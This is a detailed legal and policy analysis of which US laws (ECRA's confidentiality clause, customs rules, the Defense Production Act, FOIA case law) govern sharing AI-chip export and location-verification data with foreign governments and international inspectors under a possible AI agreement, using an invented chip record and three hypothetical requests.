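# Sharing US export-control data on AI chips with foreign governments: the legal barriers and how a statute could remove them

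## Chip data, export controls and the governments that might ask for the data

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). These controls cover advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. A company must apply to BIS for a licence to ship them to a restricted destination, and its application names the buyer, the quantity and the intended use.

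So BIS already holds a good deal of information about the trade. Congress is considering a law that would add to it by requiring some method of verifying that exported AI chips have not been diverted (a "chip mandate"). Under a mandate, the Commerce Department could end up with something close to a register of exported advanced AI chips, showing which chips they are, who has them and where. Other governments may well want to see it, especially any that have signed an agreement with the United States on AI. But US law treats most export-control information as confidential, so an official who receives such a request needs a legal basis for sharing the data.

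### Why Congress wants to know where the chips are

The controls reach past the border. If a firm in Malaysia resells a controlled chip to a firm in China, or to another firm in Malaysia, US law can apply to that sale too (the jargon is "reexport" and "in-country transfer"). But BIS has few ways of seeing such sales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a market in which some customers buy straight from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some from distributors who work through a scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia is not liable for what happens after a resale unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips, that is, to send them to a place or a user that the rules forbid. (A seller may not deliberately look away from warning signs, either.)

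In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, one of them a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the group allegedly tried to deceive inspectors by setting out non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of real servers it had already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China illegally.

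BIS is also a small agency with old technology. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the workable checks are those in which private companies do much of the labour. Much of the information relevant to data sharing will therefore start out with companies and reach the government only later, if at all.

### How to check where a chip is, and what data the check leaves

The debate in Congress centers on three methods: an on-site audit, a company attestation and a timed signal. All three produce location data, meaning information on where a chip is, but in very different amounts.

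An on-site audit produces the most data. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the data centre's operator first submits the export licence, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a floor layout or rack map, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors come from BIS or from a private auditor accredited by BIS (no accreditation scheme exists yet). They count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample, take photographs stamped with time and coordinates, copy screens from the inventory system, and write a report. All of this goes into a BIS database. A live video tour can replace the visit at lower cost, but with a greater risk of faked footage. Either way, the file contains much more than the chips' location. A rack map is useful to a burglar or saboteur, and the staff names are personal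 data.

Auditors also need a list of chips to check against, but BIS's licence applications and export filings show only what a customer has received over the years, which may differ from what is in the data centre today. BIS already requires operators in its programme for pre-approved "Validated End User" data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but its general recordkeeping rule does not require such logs.

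A company attestation is just a statement, in which the exporter or the operator vouches that the chips are where they ought to be. BIS gets the statement and perhaps the paperwork behind it, such as invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts. This is cheap and, on its own, weak. People can forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documentation low on effectiveness. (Engineers use "attestation" for something quite different: a chip proving its identity with a secret key inside it.)

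The timed signal depends on that secret key. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short challenge, the chip sends back an answer that only its own key could produce, and the server measures the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so if the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply in 5 milliseconds puts it within about 500 kilometres of the landmark. If slow network equipment delays the reply, the chip is nearer than this bound. Using several landmarks narrows the area.

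Each location check leaves a log entry with the chip's identifier, the landmark, the time and the delay. This can support a claim about which country or region a chip is in, but not which building or rack. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is small beside the chipmakers' profits. They also note that someone could evade the check by slowing the replies to obscure a chip's position, using very fast private lines to make it appear to be somewhere else, or taking over a landmark. The method also cannot locate chips while they are in a crate or a warehouse. In their plan the chipmakers run the landmarks, so Nvidia or AMD would hold the logs first.

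None of this requires anyone to record usage data, meaning information on how much a chip runs, for whom, or on what kind of work, but the same software may collect both location and usage data. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. It could also indicate which country the chips are in, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A year later, Faisal reports, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to adopt the tool, which can track processors for US government audits. If companies comply with a mandate this way, the same company will probably hold both kinds of data, and a government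 that asked for one could fairly easily get the other.

### The Chip Security Act, from May 2025 to December 2026

The leading candidate for a chip mandate is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House bill of the same name on 15 May. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that advanced chips carry a location verification mechanism before export. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. The Secretary would then have to assess further mechanisms, including "workload verification", and require chips to carry any that the Secretary judged appropriate.

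On 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version. The vote was 42–0, according to the release from the Office of Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*, and to the list of actions on the bill at wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*. (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which looks like a slip.)

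The committee's rewrite, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give Commerce a year and also change the required mechanism, which would now have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. Commerce could choose either periodic on-site audits or a ping as the mechanism. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, objects that the record of locations and end users is still optional, and wants it to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman seems right that the text leaves the record optional, so Commerce could carry out the committee's version faithfully, through audits and exception reports, without ever building a register that a foreign government would find worth requesting.

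The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, resisted the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. This is Foster's account of a private conversation. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked, Newsroom America reports.

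According to reports in mid-July 2026, the Chip Security Act would go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, would also be included. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the insertion of "negative content about China" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Yet China is the rival most likely to want the Chip Security Act's data under a future agreement.

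Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last known obstacle to the chip bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott signalled support for them for the first time on 3 December 2026. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill.

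Five days later the House printed a text of the whole defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). **Whether a chip-security section survived into that text is unconfirmed.** None of the titles of the bill's nine divisions mentions chips or export controls, but the section could be in Division I, "Other Matters". Scott's endorsement makes inclusion likely but does not confirm it. The Chip Security Act is best treated as a bill until the section is found in the final text. Anyone who means to rely on the mandate would also need to compare that section with the House committee's wording, because negotiators may have changed the required mechanism, the deadline or the optional record.

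### What the parties to an AI agreement would want from the data

No existing AI agreement would let a government demand these records. Proposed agreements tend to begin with a registry of advanced chips, their owners and the sites where they run. The reasoning is that nobody can check a limit on large-scale AI development without knowing who has the hardware for it. Some drafts also provide for monitoring how the chips are used, so that inspectors could distinguish, for example, a prohibited training run from ordinary commercial service.

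Avellar and Grunewald present export checks as a trial for later agreements, one that would give the United States better enforcement now and show which verification methods work before a treaty depends on them. One of their proposals would create most of the registry a treaty would need. BIS would keep a central list of chip serial numbers and owners, pick numbers at random, and require the holder to send the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. They concede that covering resales from third countries would require cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which may not be available everywhere.

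This is persuasive as a trial of technique, but it would leave a large gap in treaty data because an export mandate covers only exports. A chip that goes from the factory to a data centre in Texas never enters the system, and neither does a chip that a Chinese company makes and uses at home. A rival checking American compliance would care most about the chips inside the United States, and BIS's export records would contain little about them. For export enforcement it may also be enough to establish that a chip is *not* in a forbidden country, whereas a treaty registry must record where it is. Even a generous sharing arrangement would therefore give treaty partners only part of the data the proposals call for, though quite possibly the part about third countries that they could not get anywhere else.

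### An invented chip record and three invented requests

A hypothetical case makes the legal tests easier to follow. Its company, numbers and agreement are invented. Suppose that Congress has enacted a mandate and that in March 2028 the Commerce Department holds the following chip record.

| Field | Invented entry | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 512 AI chips, serial numbers TEST-0001 to TEST-0512 | Chipmaker |
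| Licence number | X-000123 | BIS |
| End user | Example Cloud Ltd | Exporter, in the licence application |
| Site | Hall 2 of a data centre in the host country | Exporter, with later updates |
| Last check | 3 March 2028, timed signal, consistent with the site | Chipmaker's landmark server |
| Monthly utilization | 71% in February 2028 | Example Cloud's monitoring software |

The host country could be Malaysia, Germany or any other place outside the United States where such chips may lawfully go. Which country it is starts to matter when its own law applies. Utilization, here the share of the month's available computing time that the chips spent working, is an unusual entry because a location check does not need it. A mandate could eventually require something like it, since the Senate bill of 2025 would oblige Commerce to require workload verification if the Secretary judged it appropriate,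 and the House committee's version would permit the same. But that second stage could take up to two years after the assessment ends, so it might well not be in force by March 2028. If Commerce has the figure by then, it may have got it another way, perhaps through a licence condition or because the company volunteered it.

Now suppose that three requests for this record arrive.

The ally's request comes from its export-control agency, which suspects that Example Cloud has quietly sold some of the 512 chips to a broker on the ally's territory. The agency asks only about this batch, and wants the identifiers, the end user, the site and the last check, but not utilization data.

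The US controls exist to restrict the rival government's access to advanced chips, but the rival has signed an AI agreement with the United States. Under the agreement, each side declares the large stocks of chips that its companies have sold abroad. To test the American declaration, the rival asks for the complete record, including utilization, and for the equivalent record of every other large batch in the host country.

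The inspection body's international staff, who carry out inspections under that same agreement, request identifiers and sites, updated monthly, to choose data centres for unannounced visits. They also request utilization figures for the centres they choose. The body is not a government, and some of its inspectors are the rival's citizens.

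## Identify the law under which the data were collected

The entries in the invented chip record reached the Commerce Department by different routes, and who may release each entry depends largely on its route. For example, BIS could have learned the end user's name, Example Cloud Ltd, from a licence application, a customs filing, an industry survey or a report under a chip mandate, and the chipmaker may know it too. An official might be free to send the name abroad if it came from one source, but face a penalty for sending the same name if it came from another.

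So an official cannot clear or refuse the record as a whole, and has to work through it entry by entry:

1. List the entries that the foreign government has asked for, and set the rest aside.
2. For each entry, find the document in which the fact first arrived. The database where it sits now is a poor guide, because BIS can copy facts from many files into one table.
3. Find the legal power behind that document. The form, letter or licence condition that asked for the information will normally cite a statute or regulation. If there is no such request on file, the company probably volunteered the information, and the Trade Secrets Act is likely to be the main restriction.
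4. Read the secrecy provision that goes with that power, and note who can lift it and what that person has to find first.
5. If the same fact arrived by two routes, keep the copies apart. An official should be able to answer from the copy with the easier rule, but has to take the fact from that file. Relabelling the restricted copy does not count.

The fifth step can help BIS avoid a second set of restrictions. In the hypothetical request, the ally wants the end user and the site, which are both in the licence application, so BIS does not need to use the customs filing. Licence applications list quantities and end users but not serial numbers, so the serial numbers probably came from the chipmaker or from an inventory, and the official has to find out which.

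### Licence files and reports to BIS

BIS collected most of the data it holds today under ECRA. The act's confidentiality clause, section 1761(h), bars public disclosure of licence applications unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest.

The only usage data in these files is the purpose the applicant declares before the chips leave. The files contain no measurements of actual use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest two ways of checking what happens afterwards. An exporter could compare the declared use with the customer's known line of business, which would test the declaration but not show what the chips do. An auditor could also examine how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to its customers. This would produce real usage data, though they class it as a novel method that export enforcement does not yet use. If BIS made such an audit a condition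 of a licence, it would collect the results under ECRA, as it does the application.

The reports that pre-approved data centres send to BIS twice a year are a more immediate possible source of usage data. An inventory log lists the chips on site but not how heavily they are used or by whom, so by itself it is location data. But BIS sets the terms of approval and could also ask an operator for customer lists or utilization figures. An official should read the terms of an operator's approval before assuming that its reports contain no usage data.

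Congress, as well as the Secretary, can make licence data public. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), on 19 November the committee's chairman used authorities under ECRA to publish information from licence applications for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. Any foreign government can now read it. This is a clumsy way to share data with a treaty partner, since everyone else gets the data too and Congress decides when to release it.

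### Records under a chip mandate

Nobody has yet collected data under a chip mandate, so the rule depends on which text Congress passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga offered in June, is worth reading closely because it has a full set of data provisions.

Under subsection (b)(3), Commerce "may" maintain the record but is still not required to. If it does, the text calls for each chip's "location and current end-user", but not its utilization.

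Commerce could also demand "the information needed to maintain the record" from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. This is a wide net. It would reach Nvidia when a server builder holds the licence, and it would reach the firm that guards the building. A chipmaker's logs of timed signals would fall within it fairly comfortably. Utilization figures would not, because a record of where a chip is and who has it can do without them. (Commerce could try to argue that a mechanism which itself reads the chip's activity makes those readings "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms", one of the amendment's examples of what it may demand. That looks like a stretch.)

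Even a carefully kept record could lack the locations of some chips. The Secretary may require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies, and one permitted mechanism is an attestation by a US-headquartered company that all its chips "are accounted for". A company could make that statement without giving an address. The inspection body, which wants a monthly list of sites, might therefore find locations for some countries but not others, unless Commerce had separately demanded them.

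Chips inside the United States are another gap. Subsection (c)(6) provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to them, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from doing so. The clause on the record does not contain the word "exported", so Commerce could perhaps enter a domestic chip in the record if it had learned about the chip in some other way. But the powers to verify a chip's location and to demand information cover only exported chips, so Commerce could not use this section to compel a company to report on a domestic data centre.

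Subsection (b)(6) applies ECRA's confidentiality clause and section 1762 to the mandate "in the same manner and to the same extent" as they apply to ECRA itself. Section 1762 exempts decisions from most ordinary administrative procedure and court review. This simplifies the official's job, because the same confidentiality test would apply to a record under the mandate and a licence application.

No provision of the amendment treats a foreign government as a possible recipient of the data. The amendment mentions foreign countries as destinations for chips and as places whose privacy or data-localization laws (which require certain data to stay in the country) may call for a flexible approach. The closest provision to one on sharing is a duty to seek public comment on "how information should be securely shared between entities", which appears in a passage about the companies that have to comply.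 The amendment therefore neither permits nor forbids sending a chip record abroad, and whether a record can be sent depends on the borrowed confidentiality clause.

The statute's silence would be awkward if the hypothetical rival were China, which is one of the amendment's "destinations of concern" because these include every country under a US arms embargo. Commerce would be giving China data from a system that Congress had built to keep chips out of that country, and could cite nothing in the statute to show that Congress had considered this.

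### How the data provisions changed between versions

Since 2025, the drafters have loosened the duty to report and strengthened the secrecy provisions. Under the U.S. Senate bill of May 2025, a licence holder would have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. This would cover even an unreported move to another building in the same city. The House committee's text of March 2026, as Rehman quotes it, called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. By June, the wording had become "may include". Commerce could therefore comply with the June version without receiving a register or regular exception reports.

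The list of people who must answer Commerce's questions has grown, though. The 2025 Senate bill covers only holders of a licence or other authorization under ECRA, which would leave out a chipmaker whose customer did the exporting.

The 2025 bill is also weaker on confidentiality. It requires only that the Secretary "prioritize confidentiality" when implementing the second stage of mechanisms, and it does not refer to section 1761(h). Because it does not amend ECRA, a company could reasonably worry that ECRA would not protect data collected under the bill. The June amendment removes that doubt. It also keeps a similar instruction for the second stage and extends it to cybersecurity risk.

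Usage data are now less likely to be collected, because the June amendment drops the 2025 bill's reference to workload verification, meaning checks on what kind of computing a chip is doing. The amendment keeps a catch-all for any other method that the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorized "use, access, or exploitation". Commerce could therefore still adopt workload verification, but it would not have to.

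It is unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's version or the defence bill that the U.S. House printed in December keeps the June provisions. A reader who has the final section can settle the matter quickly by checking whether the record is optional ("may") or mandatory ("shall"), who has to supply the information, whether section 1761(h) still applies, and whether the text names any foreign government or international body as a recipient.

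### Customs filings

Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically as Electronic Export Information. BIS, the Census Bureau and the border agency can consult this filing, and Avellar and Grunewald propose checking its parties, quantities and destinations against the licence. The filing gives the destination as of the day of export, but not where the chip goes afterwards or how it is used.

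A separate rule, 15 CFR 30.60 (*Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*), makes these filings confidential and limits their use to official purposes. The list of purposes is broad, and includes detecting treaty violations and assessing threats to international security, such as possible breaches of foreign criminal law. However, it covers only what *federal agencies* may do with the filings. A BIS analyst could use them to check US compliance with an AI agreement, but the list does not extend to sending them to a treaty partner. One item does mention fulfilling US obligations, though only under trade agreements, and an agreement limiting AI development would probably not be one.

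The regulation also bars exporters and their agents from supplying the official filing themselves, whole or in part, "to foreign entities or foreign governments for any purpose". The ban seems to cover only the official filing, so an exporter could presumably still show a foreign agency its own invoices and shipping papers, which contain many of the same facts.

The Secretary of Commerce, or an official acting for the Secretary, may still release customs filings after finding that release is in the national interest, and may attach safeguards. That finding must weigh confidentiality and national security. The power comes from title 13 of the US Code, the census title, not from ECRA. Sending a treaty partner both a licence application and the matching customs filing therefore requires a finding under each law, although the same Secretary could make both at the same time. A recipient who passes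 the filing on without permission faces civil penalties. These should worry an American contractor, but Commerce is unlikely to collect a fine from a foreign ministry.

The duty of secrecy still applies after BIS copies information into its own records, because it covers the information itself and binds every federal employee or contractor with access to it. If someone at BIS fills in the "end user" field of a chip record from a customs filing, the customs rule still applies to that name.

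The regulation also makes an exception for rough diamonds. The Kimberley Process is an international scheme in which governments certify rough diamonds, to keep stones that finance armed conflict out of the trade. The Census Bureau receives copies of these certificates under the Clean Diamond Trade Act, as well as the ordinary customs filings. A note to the regulation provides that the certificates do not count as Electronic Export Information and are not confidential under title 13. The Bureau can therefore hold two documents about the same parcel of diamonds under different confidentiality rules, because Congress provided for one of them in a separate statute.

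This is an encouraging but limited precedent for a chip agreement. The note removes one confidentiality restriction, but the Privacy Act or another law may still protect a certificate. It also does not direct anyone to send a certificate abroad. And a Kimberley certificate is much less sensitive than a list of the sites where a company keeps its AI chips, because it travels with the stones so that foreign customs officers can read it.

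### Industry surveys under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct parts of private industry for national defence. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) adds a power to compel companies to supply information, which BIS uses to survey industries that matter to defence. BIS could use a survey to ask a chipmaker who its customers are, or a cloud company how much of its capacity is in use and for what.

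BIS proposed doing this for AI in September 2024. Its rule, based on section 705, would have required American companies to report every quarter on large training runs and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. A survey like this can cover chips inside the United States and collect data on usage, and an export mandate would do little of either.

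If a company asks for confidential treatment of information collected under this power, or the President deems the information confidential, nobody may publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official exercising delegated presidential power could make that determination. Wilfully disclosing the information without that determination is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

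This test is harder to meet for a treaty partner than the ones above, for two reasons. First, the standard is national *defence*. An official could argue fairly easily that showing a rival some data would serve the national interest by building trust in an agreement, but would find it harder to show that withholding the data harms defence. Second, the ban covers disclosure in general, which leaves little room to argue that a confidential transfer between governments falls outside it. Congress has renewed much of the act for limited periods, so anyone planning a survey should check that section 705 is in force.

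### Readings that only the company holds

Some of the most revealing data may never enter a government file. One example is the performance readings from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which are usage data or close to it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could also show which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

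While the readings stay with Nvidia or its customer, the rules on government records do not apply to them. BIS does not have the readings, so it cannot grant or refuse a request for them. A treaty partner could ask the company for them directly, and the company would then have to consider its contracts, its customers' trade secrets and the law of the country where the chips are.

Once the government obtains data, the secrecy rule that applies depends on how it obtained them. Suppose Commerce wants Example Cloud's 71% figure. If it gets the figure through a licence condition, the confidentiality clause applies. If it uses a survey under the Defense Production Act, the national-defence test and the criminal penalty apply. If Example Cloud volunteers the figure with no connection to a licence, the Trade Secrets Act is probably the main obstacle. An agency that expects to share data with a treaty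 partner in 2028 should therefore consider which rule will apply before it writes the first request to a company.

The table sets the sources side by side. The row on the chip mandate follows the June 2026 amendment, which is not law.

| Source | What it can show | Governing rule | Who may release | Foreign recipients mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | Parties, quantity, declared use | ECRA section 1761(h) | Commerce Secretary, on a national interest determination; a House committee chairman also did so in November 2026 | No |
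| Reports by approved data centres | Inventory; usage if the approval requires it | ECRA section 1761(h) | Commerce Secretary, on a national interest determination | No |
| Records under a chip mandate | Location and end user; usage only through later mechanisms | ECRA section 1761(h), through subsection (b)(6) of the amendment | Commerce Secretary, on a national interest determination | No |
| Customs filings | Parties, quantity, destination at export | 15 CFR 30.60 and 13 U.S.C. 301(g) | Commerce Secretary or delegate, on a separate national-interest finding | Yes: exporters may not give them the filing |
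| Kimberley certificates (for comparison) | A certified parcel of rough diamonds | Clean Diamond Trade Act; title 13 secrecy does not apply | Depends on the Privacy Act and other nondisclosure laws | Not in the customs rule |
| Industry surveys | Whatever the survey asks, including usage and domestic chips | Defense Production Act section 705 | President or delegate, if withholding is contrary to national defence | No |
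| Company telemetry | Performance and probably country | Contracts, trade secret law and local law | The company or its customer | No federal records rule applies |
| Data a company volunteers | Whatever the company offers | Usually the Trade Secrets Act | An official with legal authority to disclose | No |

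## Apply the confidentiality clause of the Export Control Reform Act

ECRA's confidentiality clause, section 1761(h), applies to most entries in the hypothetical chip record. It bars *public* disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest.

An official who has the Secretary's finding can therefore be fairly confident that the clause permits a transfer abroad. Without the finding, the official has to argue that giving a record to a foreign ministry is not public disclosure. That argument is plausible but untested. The leading cases on the clause and its predecessor involve members of the public who requested export records, so they do not settle it.

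### What the clause protects

The clause now sits in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, and its starting point is openness: the government may withhold information obtained under ECRA "only to the extent permitted by statute". A large exception follows. It covers information that a company submits, or BIS obtains, in connection with a licence application, a recordkeeping or reporting requirement, an enforcement activity or "other operations" under ECRA. All of this "shall be withheld from public disclosure". The clause lists some examples:

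- the application and the licence themselves
- requests for BIS to classify a product or give advice, and its replies
- licence determinations and information about them
- evidence from investigations
- information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation"

In the invented record, the licence number, the end user and the site fall within the exception because they come from the licence file. The serial numbers and the timed signal would fall within it if the chipmaker supplied them under a reporting requirement. The utilization figure is covered if Example Cloud supplied it under a licence condition. If the company volunteered it, BIS would have to rely on "other operations", the vaguest phrase in the list.

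The example about international agreements protects information but does not authorize anyone to send it, even though Congress seems to have written the example for treaty data. "Furnished" could refer to records that the United States gives to a treaty partner, which would mean Congress assumed that such transfers happen and that the records stay confidential afterwards. It could also refer to what a company gives BIS so that the United States can meet an obligation. The second meaning fits the opening words better, since they are about information the government receives.

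A treaty partner will also want to know how the United States would protect the data the partner sends. If BIS receives a foreign declaration as part of its work under ECRA, the confidentiality clause should keep it from the public. But the clause may not apply if the State Department receives the declaration under an AI agreement unrelated to export controls.

### The Freedom of Information Act

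The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to make their records available "to any person" who asks, subject to nine exemptions, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, explained in a 2012 case about military technical data. If an agency denies a request, the requester can sue, and a court can order the agency to produce the records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2020).

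The relevant FOIA exemption is Exemption 3, which lets an agency withhold information that another statute keeps secret. That statute must leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of information to be withheld. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, a statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by its section number. This explains the odd wording of the confidentiality clause, under which protected information is not "subject to disclosure under section 552(b)(3)". Congress had to cite that section even though it is the exemption and does not require disclosure of anything.

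Congress has been careful to satisfy Exemption 3 since 1978, when the D.C. Circuit ruled that the confidentiality clause in the 1969 export law did not qualify. Congress then wrote section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, the source of today's clause. Section 12(c) protected information obtained to consider licence applications, or "concerning" them.

The Ninth Circuit's *Richard Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987) tested the new wording. In March 1985 Lessner had asked for a list of the American companies and individuals with licences to export to the Soviet Union, and Commerce had refused. The judges sided with Commerce, finding that Congress had meant section 12(c) to work with Exemption 3, had given Commerce only limited discretion, and had protected a fairly narrow class of information. They also rejected Lessner's argument that the section protected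 *applications* and not the names of licence holders, because licence holders are a subset of applicants.

The government had argued that Congress wanted secrecy to protect exporters from harassment by people who disliked their products or customers, but the judges found little support for this in the debates. They thought Congress was more likely worried that competitors could combine an exporter's name with other published facts to work out its commercial position. So an official should not treat a company's name as harmless just because the price and quantity are missing.

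Other courts agreed. In 2001, the Eleventh Circuit let Commerce withhold the names of companies licensed to export to Cuba, which two Florida newspapers had requested. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. US Dep't of Commerce* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let Commerce withhold information from licence applications that a research group had requested. Both courts did so even though the 1979 act had lapsed for a time, as the U.S. government (2014) pointed out in a brief against a similar request from the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

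The current clause is wider than section 12(c) because it covers reporting requirements, enforcement and international agreements as well as licensing. This would help a chip mandate, since it is doubtful that a location report arriving two years after the licence "concerns" an application, but the report is plainly information from a reporting requirement.

The wider clause still has limits. BIS had put Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker, on its Entity List of foreign parties that face extra export restrictions. The company's law firm, Husch Blackwell, filed a FOIA request for the proposals behind that decision. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them. In October 2025, Judge John Bates ruled that BIS had taken "too expansive a view" of the clause, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). Bates wrote that the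 clause's list of protected information is not exhaustive, but that other information is protected only if it comes from an operation or activity similar to those listed.

Bates then asked for more briefing. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) records that on 7 April 2026 he upheld BIS's withholding under both the confidentiality clause and the exemption for classified information, and rejected the law firm's reading of the clause. The documents in that case were internal proposals, which are much less closely related to a licence file than a serial number or a location check is. Only a volunteered utilization figure in the invented record seems close enough to the clause's limit to worry about.

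### Congress and other federal agencies

The clause has separate rules for Congress. BIS must give export-control information to a committee with jurisdiction when its chairman or senior minority member asks. The committee may not disclose what companies submitted in confidence unless the *full committee* determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Anyone citing the House chairman's release of chip licence data in November 2026 as a precedent should check whether the full committee made that determination. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can also obtain the information, but its staff may pass confidential material only to Congress.

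A treaty partner may dislike that any declaration it sends to BIS could go to a congressional committee, which could vote to publish it. BIS could not promise otherwise, because the clause does not authorize withholding anything from Congress.

Paragraph (3) of the clause requires federal agencies that help to enforce ECRA to exchange relevant information with one another, subject to protection for intelligence and law-enforcement sources. It also allows BIS to share licensing and enforcement information with any other federal agency "on a case-by-case basis". It does not mention foreign agencies.

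### Is a transfer to a foreign government "public disclosure"?

On a narrow reading, the clause keeps records from the public but does not restrict confidential exchanges between governments. This is the more natural meaning of the words, because the public does not see a file that Washington sends to Berlin if both governments keep it confidential.

The history of the wording also supports a narrow reading. Section 12(c) provided that information the government obtained up to June 1980 "shall not be published or disclosed". For later licensing information, Congress barred only "public disclosure", and it used the same phrase in ECRA. It could have kept the broader ban, as it did in the Defense Production Act.

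The best authority for this reading is *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), an opinion of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits. The opinion addressed whether Commerce could routinely pass export data to domestic law-enforcement and intelligence agencies.

The Department started with the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which lets a federal agency share information it has collected through standard forms with another agency unless some other law forbids it. A law that bars only public disclosure does not count. The Department concluded that section 12(c) was such a law because its ban is "directed solely at public disclosure", and that even the older wording, "published or disclosed", covered only disclosure to the public. Commerce could therefore share what it had collected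 on forms with other agencies without any finding by the Secretary.

The Department was more cautious about information that had not come from standard forms. It warned that the lack of a ban may not amount to permission, partly because the Trade Secrets Act requires legal authority for disclosing business secrets. But it did not have to settle the point, because the Secretary could supply the authority by making a national interest determination. The Department reasoned that if the Secretary may release a record to everyone, the Secretary may also release it to one agency.

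A later case, about disclosure to foreign governments, gives the narrow reading some support. In August 1995 Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the United Nations, showed classified photographs to a closed session of the Security Council, whose permanent members include Russia and China. The photographs were of the area around Srebrenica, a town that Bosnian Serb forces had seized and where they were accused of mass killings. An advocacy group requested the photographs under FOIA and argued that the government, having shown them to the Council, could no longer withhold them. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), Judge Garland ruled that the government could keep withholding the photographs it had not released, even though foreign diplomats had seen them.

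This case is helpful but indirect. It was about whether the government could still withhold the photographs from the public, not whether Albright was allowed to show them. It also involved a different secrecy law, covering intelligence sources and methods. And Albright only displayed the pictures, whereas a treaty partner would receive a file and keep it.

The wide reading relies on paragraph (3), which permits BIS to share a record with another federal agency "on a case-by-case basis". BIS would not need this permission if the clause barred disclosure only to the general public. Congress evidently thought the permission was necessary, and gave it only for federal agencies. On this view, a foreign government is not a permitted recipient and counts as part of the public.

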